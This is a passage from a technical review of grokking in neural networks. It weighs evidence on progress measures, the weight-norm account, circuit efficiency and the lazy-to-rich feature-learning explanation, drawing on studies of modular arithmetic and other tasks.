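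Sparsity in particular may be a by-product of the training settings. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which studies networks trained on a physicists' model of magnetism, links rising sparsity to the combination of weight decay and large starting weights. With standard starting weights and no weight decay, sparsity did not change and the network did not grok. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) argues that several general measures, including weight sparsity, detect grokking well but lack a theory of why generalization is late.

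### Measures that change earlier

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked at how neurons share information. They used a quantity called O-information, which for $n$ neurons is

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X) + \sum_i \left[ H(X_i) - H(X_{-i}) \right]$$

where $H$ is entropy (uncertainty, in bits), $X$ is all the neurons together, $X_i$ is one of them and $X_{-i}$ is all the others. The result is positive when neurons mostly repeat one another, which is redundancy, and negative when they carry information only in combination, which is synergy. Three identical random bits give +1. Two independent random bits and a third that records whether they differ give −1, because any two of them look unrelated but together they determine the third.

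Clauw and colleagues found distinct phases in these quantities before grokking. They concluded that synergy causes the jump in test accuracy, and reported that weight decay and the starting weights can strengthen the synergistic phase. But those settings also change much else in a network, so this is only indirect evidence that synergy is the cause.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how many directions a network uses to represent its inputs. They ran 512 training examples through a one-layer transformer and recorded the 128 numbers that the network produces for each one just before the logits. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of these numbers give the amount of variation along each of 128 perpendicular directions. If $p_k$ is the share of the variation along direction $k$, the spectral entropy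 is

$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log 128}$$

Spectral entropy equals 1 if the variation is the same in every direction and 0 if it is all in one direction. On addition modulo 97, it fell from about 0.78 at the start, the value for 44 equally used directions, to 0.61 when the network grokked, the value for 19. The decline closely followed the growth of wave patterns in the network (a correlation of −0.82), so spectral entropy seems to track circuit formation, and it can be calculated without knowing the key frequencies.

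Truong and colleagues report that in all ten runs, entropy collapsed before grokking, by an average of 1,020 steps. They define a collapse as a fall of more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps, and they date grokking from the step at which test accuracy reaches 99%, so part of the lead may overlap with the rise in test accuracy. They also describe an entropy of 0.61 as a critical threshold that networks cross before they generalize, but they obtained this figure by averaging the entropy at the moment of grokking.

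Neural collapse starts earlier still. In this pattern, a network's internal representations of examples with the same answer bunch tightly together, and the bunches move apart. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, measured it by comparing the spread $V_c$ within each class with the distance between class averages $\mu_c$:

$$\text{NCC} = \sum_{c \neq c'} \frac{V_c + V_{c'}}{2\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2}$$

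A low value means tight, well-separated bunches. In a two-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the value was already falling during memorization. Han and colleagues compared it with relative flatness, which measures how sharply the training loss curves as the last layer's weights change:

$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'} \rangle \, \mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

Here $w_s$ is a row of the last layer's weight matrix and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to two such rows. Multiplying by the weights corrects for the fact that a network can enlarge one layer and shrink the next without changing its answers, which would distort a measure of curvature alone. A low $\kappa$ means a flat solution. $\kappa$ stayed high throughout memorization and dropped sharply only when the network began to generalize. This fits poorly with Millidge's amended account,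 in which the weights drift gradually toward flatter regions, although Han and colleagues looked at only one layer.

### Changing a measure on purpose

Timing alone doesn't show whether a property causes generalization or is a side effect. Han and colleagues therefore changed the loss to discourage each property in turn. When they penalized bunching in an image classifier, neural collapse disappeared but accuracy was unaffected. So a network can generalize without neural collapse, even though collapse comes before the jump in test accuracy in grokking runs.

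Penalizing flatness did reduce accuracy. Validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, stayed low until the researchers removed the penalty at epoch 200, then rose sharply. With the penalty kept throughout training, accuracy ended at about 60% instead of 78%. On 100 classes from ImageNet, it ended at 38% instead of 43%.

These results support a role for flatness, but "necessary" is too strong. An accuracy of 60% on ten classes is far above chance, so the networks generalized considerably without being flat. The penalty also works only while the network is unsure of its answers, so it conflicts directly with the ordinary loss and could hurt accuracy for that reason alone. The experiments used image classifiers, whereas Han and colleagues had measured the timing in arithmetic networks. They also note that encouraging flatness does little to improve generalization.

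Truong and colleagues tried to keep spectral entropy from falling during training by blending each example's internal representation with 10% of another example's at every step. Grokking came about 5,000 steps later on average ($p = 0.044$). In a second version, they also rescaled the weights so that the weight norm followed its usual course. The delay grew to about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 runs grokked within the 50,000-step limit. This is fairly good evidence that weight norm alone doesn't explain the delay.

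Blending examples also alters the gradients, so it is weaker evidence about entropy. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this and call their evidence interventional rather than fully causal. All ten runs in the first version still generalized, so either blending did not keep the entropy high for long, or a network can generalize without low entropy.

Compression has been tested less directly. DeMoss and colleagues added a penalty that favors simple weight matrices, and the resulting networks grokked and were more compressible than any others in the study. But their method also included weight decay and random noise in the weights, and networks trained with weight decay alone grokked too.

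### Entropy collapse without grokking

Truong and colleagues also found a case in which low entropy was not enough for grokking. They trained a transformer and a multilayer perceptron (a plain network without attention) on the same arithmetic task modulo 41. Both memorized the training set within 500 steps. The transformer's entropy fell, and the model grokked at about step 1,600. The perceptron's entropy fell much further, from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy was still near zero after 80,000 steps.

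This is probably because the perceptron compressed its representation into directions unrelated to addition. The correlation between its main directions and the relevant waves never exceeded about 0.05, whereas in the transformer this correlation grew. Spectral entropy depends on how many directions a network uses, regardless of whether they are the right ones.

Truong and colleagues suggest that attention explains the difference, but Gromov's plain networks learned the Fourier solution without it. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that results with plain networks soon overturned the idea that grokking depends on the transformer architecture. The perceptron's failure may therefore be due to its design or training settings.

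## Does shrinking weight norm cause the delay?

In *Omnigrok*, the MIT physicists Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark argued that the delay is the time weight decay takes to shrink a network's large weights, because the network generalizes only once they are smaller.

### The L and the U

Liu and colleagues fixed the weight norm at many different values, trained the network to the lowest training loss it could reach at each one, and recorded the training and test losses. The plot of training loss against the norm looks like an L. The loss is high when the weights are too small to fit the data, then drops to almost zero and stays there as the norm increases. The plot of test loss looks like a U, with its lowest point in a middle range that they call the Goldilocks zone. The memorizing solutions are above that zone, where training loss is near zero and test loss is high.

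A network that starts above the zone quickly reaches a nearby memorizing solution. The gradient there almost vanishes, which leaves weight decay as the main force on the weights. If nothing opposes it, the norm falls from its starting value $\lVert w_0 \rVert$ to the zone at $\lVert w_c \rVert$ in about

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda} \ln\frac{\lVert w_0 \rVert}{\lVert w_c \rVert}$$

steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, unopposed weights shrink by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) in 1,000 steps if weight decay is 1, and in 10,000 steps if it is 0.1. A network whose norm has to fall to a third of its size would need about 1,100 steps in the first case and 11,000 in the second.

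Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network that had to imitate another network from 100 examples. Starting from weights twice the usual size, it never generalized without weight decay. With weight decay, the time it needed to generalize was inversely proportional to the amount of decay, while the time it needed to fit the training set didn't change. Starting from weights half the usual size, it generalized quickly with or without weight decay.

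Arithmetic networks grok even from ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues tracked the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used and found that memorizing itself pushed the norm above the zone. The norm later fell below its starting value. When Liu's team held the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

Free shrinkage is still too fast to explain the standard run. Nanda and colleagues' main network spent about 8,600 steps between memorizing and generalizing, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. Weight decay alone would have shrunk a weight more than 5,000-fold in that time, so the training loss must have opposed the shrinkage for much of it. Liu and colleagues allow for this in a fuller version of their account, in which the weights first shrink freely, then slide along the boundary where shrinking further would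 raise the training loss. The total time is still inversely proportional to weight decay, and in the transformer this relation held over roughly two orders of magnitude.

### Images, reviews and molecules

Liu and colleagues then used their account to produce grokking on ordinary data: handwritten digits (MNIST), movie reviews labeled positive or negative (IMDb) and the properties of small molecules (QM9).

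| Dataset | Training examples | Starting weights | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 of 60,000 | Enlarged, up to 9 times | Varied | Fits quickly, test accuracy improves much later |
| IMDb | 1,000 of 50,000 | 6 times usual | 1 | Fits within 100 steps, starts to generalize around step 1,000 |
| QM9 | 200 | 3 times usual | 0 | Test loss drops sharply around step 10,000 |

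Liu and colleagues had to train networks in unusual ways to get grokking, discarding most of the data and inflating the starting weights. With ordinary starting weights, they saw no grokking on any of the three datasets. They call the IMDb signal weak, and the rise there was less sharp than on arithmetic. Their explanation is that raw images are already a good representation of the problem. Learning a better one raises accuracy from about 95% to 100% on MNIST, but from chance to 100% on modular arithmetic.

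The QM9 run doesn't fit the theory easily because it used no weight decay. Liu and colleagues infer that something else in training acted as a regularizer, but they don't identify it.

### A theorem about two speeds

Boursier and colleagues gave the idea of a slow drift toward smaller weights a rigorous form. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, on a training loss $F$ with weight decay:

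$$\dot w = -\nabla F(w) - \lambda w$$

They proved that, as $\lambda$ approaches zero, training splits into two phases:

1. The weights follow nearly the same path as they would without weight decay, and approach a set of points where the gradient of $F$ is zero.
2. After a time of order $1/\lambda$, the weights drift along this set in whichever direction reduces the norm fastest.

Part of the pull from weight decay would take the weights off the set and raise the training loss, so the gradient cancels it. The gradient does not oppose the rest of the pull, which points along the set, so the weights move along the set at a speed proportional to $\lambda$. In ordinary training, a time of $1/\lambda$ corresponds to $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, the same scale as in the AdamW example.

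The theorem concerns only optimization, and Boursier and colleagues point out that it does not by itself imply any improvement on test data. For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs $w_1 w_2 x$ and has to learn to output $x$. Every pair with $w_1 w_2 = 1$ fits perfectly. If training first reaches (4, 0.25), weak weight decay then slowly moves the weights toward (1, 1), and the norm falls from about 4.0 to 1.4. But the model's predictions stay the same throughout, so its test loss does not change.

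The theorem explains grokking only if we also assume that solutions with smaller norms generalize better. Boursier and colleagues say this is often true, and other researchers have proved that test performance also improves in linear models with weight decay (ridge regression). But Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, found that the assumption fails when a model has to recover a list of numbers, most of them zero, from a limited set of measurements. Weight decay alone caused a late, abrupt change in the test error, but the model did not generalize. A penalty on the sum of the numbers' absolute values did lead to grokking, because it favors lists with many zeros.

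The theorem also assumes that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. It therefore doesn't cover classification tasks in which the network can separate the classes perfectly, because the weights then grow without limit. These tasks include the standard arithmetic experiments, which use cross-entropy. Boursier and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic regression tasks, where the model predicts a quantity instead of choosing a class. They say that, to their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay, but the QM9 run looks like a counterexample.

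### A formula for the delay

If shrinkage sets the delay, researchers should be able to calculate the delay from the norms. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, proposed that

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

where $V$ is the squared weight norm, first when the network has memorized the training set and then after it has generalized, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which $V$ shrinks per step. They report that 293 training runs confirm this "norm-separation delay law". Their own tables support it less well:

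| Change | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 1 to 0.1 | Delay 8.5 times as long | About 12 times |
| Learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 | 20 times as long, if the norms stay the same | 119 times (total time to grok) |
| Modulus from 53 to 127 | Delay falls from 1,679 to 1,004 steps | Falls from 2,086 to 585 |

The formula predicts the direction of each change correctly, but not the size. Truong and colleagues cite a good straight-line fit for the learning rate ($R^2 = 0.92$), but the line gives a negative number of steps at the two highest learning rates. Their best evidence comes from the runs with different moduli, where the correlation between formula and measurement is 0.91. However, these networks always trained on half the table, so a larger modulus also meant more training examples, which could shorten the delay for other reasons.

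The formula is worst at predicting how the delay varies between runs with the same settings. Across ten random starting points, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of about 0.02, though this is a weak test because the delays differed little and were measured coarsely. In a larger set of 60 runs, the predictions were off by 34.6% on average, and 57 of them were too long. The delays varied by only about 19% around their mean, so guessing the mean every time would have been more accurate.

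Truong and colleagues measured a decay rate $\gamma$ of about 0.0014 and concluded that AdamW amplifies weight decay, because the learning rate times the weight decay is only 0.001. But $V$ is a squared norm, so weight decay alone would shrink it at a rate of 0.002 per step. The measured rate is slower, which suggests that the training loss was counteracting some of the decay.

They also present a theorem that a delay can occur only if the norm is larger at memorization than after generalization. With weight decay of 2, the two squared norms were almost equal (599 and 602), but three of ten networks still grokked, after more than 40,000 steps. If those networks fit the training set early, their delayed generalization contradicts the theorem.

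### Grokking while the norm grows

Several teams have produced grokking without any fall in the norm. Golechha took Liu and colleagues' MNIST setup, with starting weights eight times the usual size, and subtracted a small multiple of the squared norm from the loss:

$$L' = L - \delta \sum_i w_i^2, \qquad \delta = 2 \times 10^{-10}$$

Training now rewarded larger weights. The multiplier is tiny, but Adam rescales small gradients, so it can still outweigh weight decay once the training loss is close to zero. The norm rose throughout training, and test accuracy still improved long after the network had fit the training set. Golechha concluded that weight norm is not the cause of grokking. The result is evidence against the idea that the norm has to fall, but it comes from one small setup, and Golechha found $\delta$ by manual search. In a second experiment, on IMDb reviews without this reward,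 the norm fell as usual.

Experiments on arithmetic also suggest that grokking doesn't require a shrinking weight norm. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi trained networks on modular addition and subtraction using Adam without weight decay. The networks grokked even though the norm rose continuously. Kumar and colleagues also report grokking with a rising norm.

Notsawo and colleagues suggest that weight decay is one of many slow-acting penalties that can produce the delay. They replaced it with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, or with one that favors simple weight matrices, and networks grokked addition modulo 97 under both. With the first penalty, the ordinary weight norm grew even as the network generalized. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a weak penalty of any suitable kind takes effect after a number of steps proportional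 to $1/(\eta\beta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is the penalty's strength. If the penalty favors solutions that generalize, the result is grokking.

### Holding the norm fixed

Under ordinary weight decay, networks tend to grok at a characteristic norm, which defenders of the norm account can cite as evidence. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), Manir and Rupa compared five networks of the same width and found that their norms at grokking varied by only 14.5%, although they took very different times to grok. But this could mean either that small weights let a network generalize or that a network can reduce its weights once it has found a solution that generalizes. Varma and colleagues argue for the second explanation in their account of circuit efficiency.

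To find out whether the norm has an effect of its own, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, took control of it. They trained a plain two-layer network on addition modulo 59. Left alone, it grokked when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. In other runs they waited until the network had memorized the training set, then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value:

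| Norm, relative to 54.6 | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so grokking didn't require a particular value. But the time to grok grew roughly exponentially with the norm, and raising the norm by about half made grokking take 19 times as long. Rescaling the weights once, without constraining them afterward, had little effect because the norm soon returned to its usual path.

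This is the best evidence that weight norm matters, but it also undermines the original explanation. The norm in these runs did not shrink after the clamp began, yet the networks still took thousands of steps to generalize, so the delay can't simply be the time that shrinking takes. Large weights seem to slow down whatever builds the generalizing solution.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that the key factor is the effective learning rate, meaning the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. An update of a given size changes a network proportionally less when its weights are large. In their transformers, holding the weight norm constant led to fast, reliable generalization, and the learning rate mattered more than weight decay.

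The relative size of updates can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, raising the learning rate eightfold should have sped up grokking more than cutting the norm by a third. In Truong and colleagues' experiment, the higher learning rate sped it up only 1.7 to 3.2 times. Large weights may also delay grokking by producing large logits, which make the network so confident on its training examples that they yield almost no gradient.

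The effect of the norm also depends on the architecture. Many transformers use layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, so the size of earlier weights matters much less. Keeping the norm high no longer had a strong effect when Truong and colleagues added layer normalization to a transformer. After Lyle and colleagues added it to theirs, networks with a constant norm stopped generalizing until the team also let the normalization layers' own scale shrink.

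Even where the norm affects the delay, so does what the network is learning. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained transformers on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss term that pulled together the representations of examples with the same answer. The term made the norm two to three times as large as usual, but 22 of 30 networks generalized within 50,000 epochs. Howe then forced 15 networks trained without the term to follow the norms from those runs, and none generalized in that time. Grouping examples at random instead of by answer also prevented generalization in all 20 runs. But when Howe held the norm low without the extra term, networks grokked a median of 8.6 times faster than usual.

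## Does weight decay favor the cheaper of two competing solutions?

Large weights slow grokking, but that doesn't explain why a network would change its method when it already answers every training example correctly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that the change reduces the weight norm, because the generalizing circuit needs smaller weights than the memorizing one.

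A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits for its weight norm. If two circuits are scaled to produce logits of the same average size, the one with the smaller weight norm is more efficient, or cheaper.

Once a circuit gets every training example right, larger weights make it more confident, which lowers the cross-entropy loss. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and training settles where the two effects balance. If a network contains two circuits that both fit the training set, it can keep the same logits at a lower total weight norm by strengthening the circuit that needs less norm to produce them and weakening the other. Training accuracy stays perfect throughout, and test accuracy rises if the strengthened circuit is the one that generalizes.

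### A simulation with two lookup tables

On this account, grokking needs a generalizing circuit alongside the memorizing one, and the generalizing circuit has to be both cheaper and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these ingredients are enough with a simulation that contains no neural network. Two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits. Both give the right answer on every training example, but on test examples one is right and the other is confidently wrong. Gradient descent adjusts only the strength $w$ of each table. Running a table at strength $w$ costs a norm of

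$$w^{1/\kappa} P$$

where $P$ is the table's cost at strength 1 and $\kappa$ is 1.2. The generalizing table has $P = 1$ and the memorizing table has $P = 2$.

The researchers controlled the speed of learning by making each strength the product of two factors, because gradient descent then changes each factor in proportion to the other. One factor starts at zero in both tables. The other starts at 1 for the memorizing table and 0.005 for the generalizing one, so the generalizing strength at first grows 40,000 times more slowly.

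| Generalizing table | Result |
|---|---|
| Cheaper and slower | Grokking: the table grows noticeably only by step 2,500, then replaces the memorizing table |
| More expensive ($P = 4$) and slower | The table never grows, and test loss stays high |
| Cheaper and equally fast | Test loss falls together with training loss, so there is no delay |

Varma and colleagues also proved how the two tables' strengths compare when the loss is at its minimum. If $\kappa$ is below 2, each table's strength is proportional to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$. With $\kappa = 1.2$ the exponent is −3, so the generalizing table, whose $P$ is half the memorizing table's, ends up eight times as strong. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the table with the smaller $P$ has all the strength.

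The simulation shows that the three ingredients can produce grokking, but the researchers set each solution's efficiency and learning speed by hand, so it can't show that real networks have those ingredients.

### Why the costs should cross

Suppose a network has learned $D$ examples and receives one more. If its circuit already predicts the new answer, the weights can stay as they are. If not, the network has to spend extra norm to fit the example. A memorizing circuit fails on nearly every new example, so its cost rises with the size of the dataset, while the cost of a generalizing circuit stays the same. With only a handful of examples, memorizing should be cheaper. The costs therefore cross at some critical dataset size $D_{\text{crit}}$:

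$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}}$$

Well above this size, weight decay favors the generalizing circuit and the network should grok, while well below it the network should keep memorizing. Changing the strength of weight decay should not move the crossing point, because it changes the penalty per unit of norm equally for both circuits.

Varma and colleagues drew two further predictions from this. The first, which they called ungrokking, is that a network that has grokked should lose its ability to generalize if it continues training on fewer than $D_{\text{crit}}$ examples, because memorizing them then takes a smaller weight norm than generalizing. The second, semi-grokking, is that a network trained on close to $D_{\text{crit}}$ examples might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling test accuracy.

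### Tests on addition modulo 113

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer transformers. To measure the parameter norm required for memorizing, they trained networks on random answers, which leave no rule to find. For generalizing, they trained networks on large parts of the real table and kept those with over 95% of their logits (by norm) in the wave pattern of the Fourier circuit. For a given logit size, the memorizing networks needed a larger parameter norm as the dataset grew, but the generalizing networks did not. The required norm varied a lot between random starting points, however, and some memorizing networks needed less than some generalizing ones.

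Later data also suggest that the weight norm needed to generalize doesn't depend on the amount of training data. When Truong and colleagues studied addition modulo 59 without constraining the weight norm, networks grokked at nearly the same norm (between 54.8 and 56.4) whether they were trained on 30% of the addition table or 65%. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs it tracked with delayed generalization. Circuit efficiency and *Omnigrok* both predict this drop, so it doesn't help decide between them.

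Ungrokking is the theory's best evidence. The team trained networks on the full addition table, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply from near 100% to near zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Test accuracy varied with dataset size in almost the same way at different strengths of weight decay. Networks also ungrokked on other arithmetic and permutation tasks, mostly at dataset sizes that did not depend on weight decay. The networks already answered every example in the smaller datasets correctly, so nothing in the data contradicted the generalizing solution. An explanation based only on large starting weights would not predict that the networks would lose that solution.

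Semi-grokking was harder to find, because the time to grok rises very steeply as the dataset shrinks. Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050. At least six had clearly semi-grokked when training ended. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached a test accuracy of about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. The researchers suspect it had learned a different generalizing circuit that needed a smaller weight norm.

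This is a weaker test because the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it, so finding no semi-grokked runs would not have refuted it. In the simulation, whether the tables contribute together or one takes over depends on $\kappa$, which nobody has measured in a real network.

The experiments also show that the critical dataset size depends on where training starts. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples ended with a test accuracy of around 70%. Networks that had already grokked fell to the same accuracy only when the dataset shrank to between 800 and 1,000 examples. If the efficiency of the two solutions alone determined the outcome, the starting point would make no difference. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. On small datasets,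 networks that started from a generalizing solution also reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. Weight decay therefore seems to favor the most efficient solution that training can reach, which may not be the most efficient one that exists.

### Two groups of neurons

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, saw control of a network's predictions shift from one group of neurons to another. They used the sparse parity problem with 40 input positions, three of which affect the answer, and trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples with weight decay. To find the neurons that controlled the predictions, they removed as many neurons as they could without changing any prediction, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights.

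The network's answers depended on a large share of its neurons before grokking, but on only six or eight afterward. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of the three relevant values its own, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six. A solution with four exists, but none of their five networks learned it.

The neurons that eventually took over had about the same average norm as the rest until shortly before the jump in test accuracy. Their norm then grew rapidly while that of the other neurons slowly decayed. Circuit efficiency predicts this kind of exchange, which would not be visible in a network's total norm. But Merrill and colleagues did not compare the two groups' logits for a given norm, so they did not show that efficiency caused the takeover.

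They also found that the early, dense group does more than memorize. In a transformer trained on modular addition, test accuracy before grokking was above chance, and it matched the share of test pairs that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result in its training set. On division, where the order matters, accuracy before grokking was near zero. Varma and colleagues measured memorization with random answers, where swapping doesn't help, so they probably overestimated the weight norm needed to memorize real sums. The difference should be modest, because with 30% of the table as training data, storing each pair and its swapped version as one entry saves about 15% of the entries.

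In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on half of a modular addition table after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. The memorizing and generalizing solutions therefore gave different answers on the corrupted examples. Without weight decay, the network memorized the wrong answers and still generalized almost perfectly to the test set. Memorization and generalization relied on different neurons. Removing the neurons with the least wave-like weights reduced accuracy on the corrupted examples but left test accuracy high, while removing those with the most wave-like weights reduced test accuracy.

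With enough weight decay, the memorizing neurons almost disappeared. The network first fit all the training examples, including those with corrupted answers. It later gave the true sums for those examples instead, so its training accuracy fell to about 65%. This is good evidence that weight decay removes memorization, even when this raises the training loss. But the networks without weight decay had also learned the generalizing solution, so weight decay did not make it form.

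### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, since networks can grok without it, as in the division run of Power and colleagues and Gromov's plain networks. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker preference for efficient circuits, and that the two effects add up. Reducing weight decay would then lengthen the delay rather than prevent grokking. This is plausible, but they did not test it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a late collapse of test accuracy on the original dataset without weight decay, which the theory also doesn't cover.

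Penalties other than weight decay are less of a problem for the theory. The theorem about how strength divides between circuits also holds for other measures of weight size, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values. The theory can therefore accommodate the growing weight norm that Notsawo and colleagues saw when training penalized that sum, if the winning circuit is the one that training penalizes least.

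In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh and colleagues criticize this idea more directly, reporting that networks can grok below the critical dataset size and also without weight decay. They trained a teacher network on arithmetic modulo 113, then trained a student network on arithmetic modulo 107, partly by having it imitate the teacher's output probabilities. With 20% of the table, students generalized quickly with or without weight decay, while networks without a teacher failed to generalize within 30,000 steps.

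These results are more compatible with circuit efficiency than they seem. Singh and colleagues put the critical size at about 25% of the table, but Varma and colleagues saw networks generalize on 12% after millions of epochs, so the networks without a teacher may have needed more training. The teacher also matters to the claim about weight decay. With 30% of the table and no teacher, networks with weight decay had grokked after 15,000 steps, but networks without it had not. A student that imitates a grokked network receives information about the rule that the answers alone don't provide, so its success is weak evidence of which solution training would favor without a teacher.

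Another possibility is that training favors solutions for a reason other than norm. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, rank solutions by how many nearby weight settings work almost as well. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, then for small $\varepsilon$

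$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Here $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, not the strength of weight decay. A low value means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so noisy training should spend more time near that solution. In networks learning addition modulo 53, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved.

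The theoretical half of their case is less convincing. For a network with 1,024 neurons, the size used in that experiment, their formulas give the memorizing solution a coefficient of at most 27,136 and the generalizing solution a coefficient of 80,896, the opposite of the order they propose. The memorizing formula treats the hidden layer as frozen, so the two numbers aren't really comparable. Cullen and colleagues also leave open what determines when a network moves from one solution to the other.

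### Why is the generalizing circuit slower?

Truong and colleagues point out that circuit efficiency, too, identifies which solution the network ends up with but not how long the transition takes. Varma and colleagues themselves list the slow development of generalizing circuits among the puzzles they leave unexplained.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether the difference in speed between memorizing and generalizing matters. They trained transformers of many sizes on half the division table for each of ten primes between 97 and 139, and measured how long each size took to generalize. They also measured how long each size took to memorize the same amount of random data. Small networks generalized faster than they could memorize, and had no delay. This was true even of networks with more than enough weights to memorize the training set, which Song and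 Ye estimate takes about 55,000 weights for the prime 113. Larger networks did both faster, but memorizing sped up more, and grokking began near the size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing.

Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, but the predictions were typically about 48% too high. Song and Ye also predicted that no network size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, because larger tables take longer to memorize. They found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The results fit the simulation, in which the delay vanished when the generalizing table was no slower. But the measured time to generalize may include some memorizing, so it isn't fully independent of the time to memorize.

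Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, proposes a reason why general features form late. In a two-layer network, the output layer first fits the training answers using the hidden layer's random features. Until then, the gradient reaching the hidden layer is mostly noise, at least with ordinary starting weights. Weight decay then keeps the fit slightly imperfect, and the remaining error gives the hidden neurons a useful signal. General features depend on this signal, and its strength is proportional to weight decay, so weight decay helps build the generalizing circuit as well as favoring it afterward. On addition modulo 71, Tian's networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

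Tian also gives a different explanation for the critical dataset size. For addition modulo $M$, about $M \log M$ of the $M^2$ pairs are enough to keep the wave-like features stable. With too few pairs, they become unstable and memorizing features replace them. A network could therefore ungrok because its generalizing solution has become unstable, even if that solution still needs only small weights. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) finds a threshold in networks with 12,000 weights, but both explanations predict one, so this result doesn't show which is right.

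Near the threshold, Tian's networks could reach either solution. When trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 127, they learned waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized at 0.005. The learning rate doesn't change how much norm either solution needs, so norm alone can't have determined which one they reached.

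## Is grokking a late switch from fixed to learned features?

Tian's networks first fit their training answers with random features and built useful ones only later. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed that this order can explain grokking. If the random starting features suit the task badly, test performance improves only once the features change, which may be long after the network has fit its training data.

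### The lazy regime

While the weights $w$ stay close to their starting values $w_0$, a linear approximation describes the network's output well:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ lists how much the output for input $x$ changes when each weight changes slightly. These numbers act as features of $x$, and they can depend on $x$ in complicated ways. In the linear approximation around $w_0$, training doesn't change the features, only how much each one counts. Training is lazy while this approximation holds and rich when the features change.

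The features determine what carries over from one example to another. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x')$$

When a gradient step corrects the output for a training example $x'$, the output for $x$ changes in proportion to the kernel $K(x,x')$. The kernel therefore measures the similarity between inputs, and in the lazy regime it doesn't change during training.

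Training is lazy if the weights only have to move a little, relative to their size, to fit the data. For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs $w_1 w_2$, and training has to raise the output by 1. The kernel is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. If both weights start at 10, they only need to grow to about 10.05, and the kernel rises by 1%, from 200 to 202. If both start at 0.1, they have to grow to about 1, and the kernel becomes about 100 times as large.

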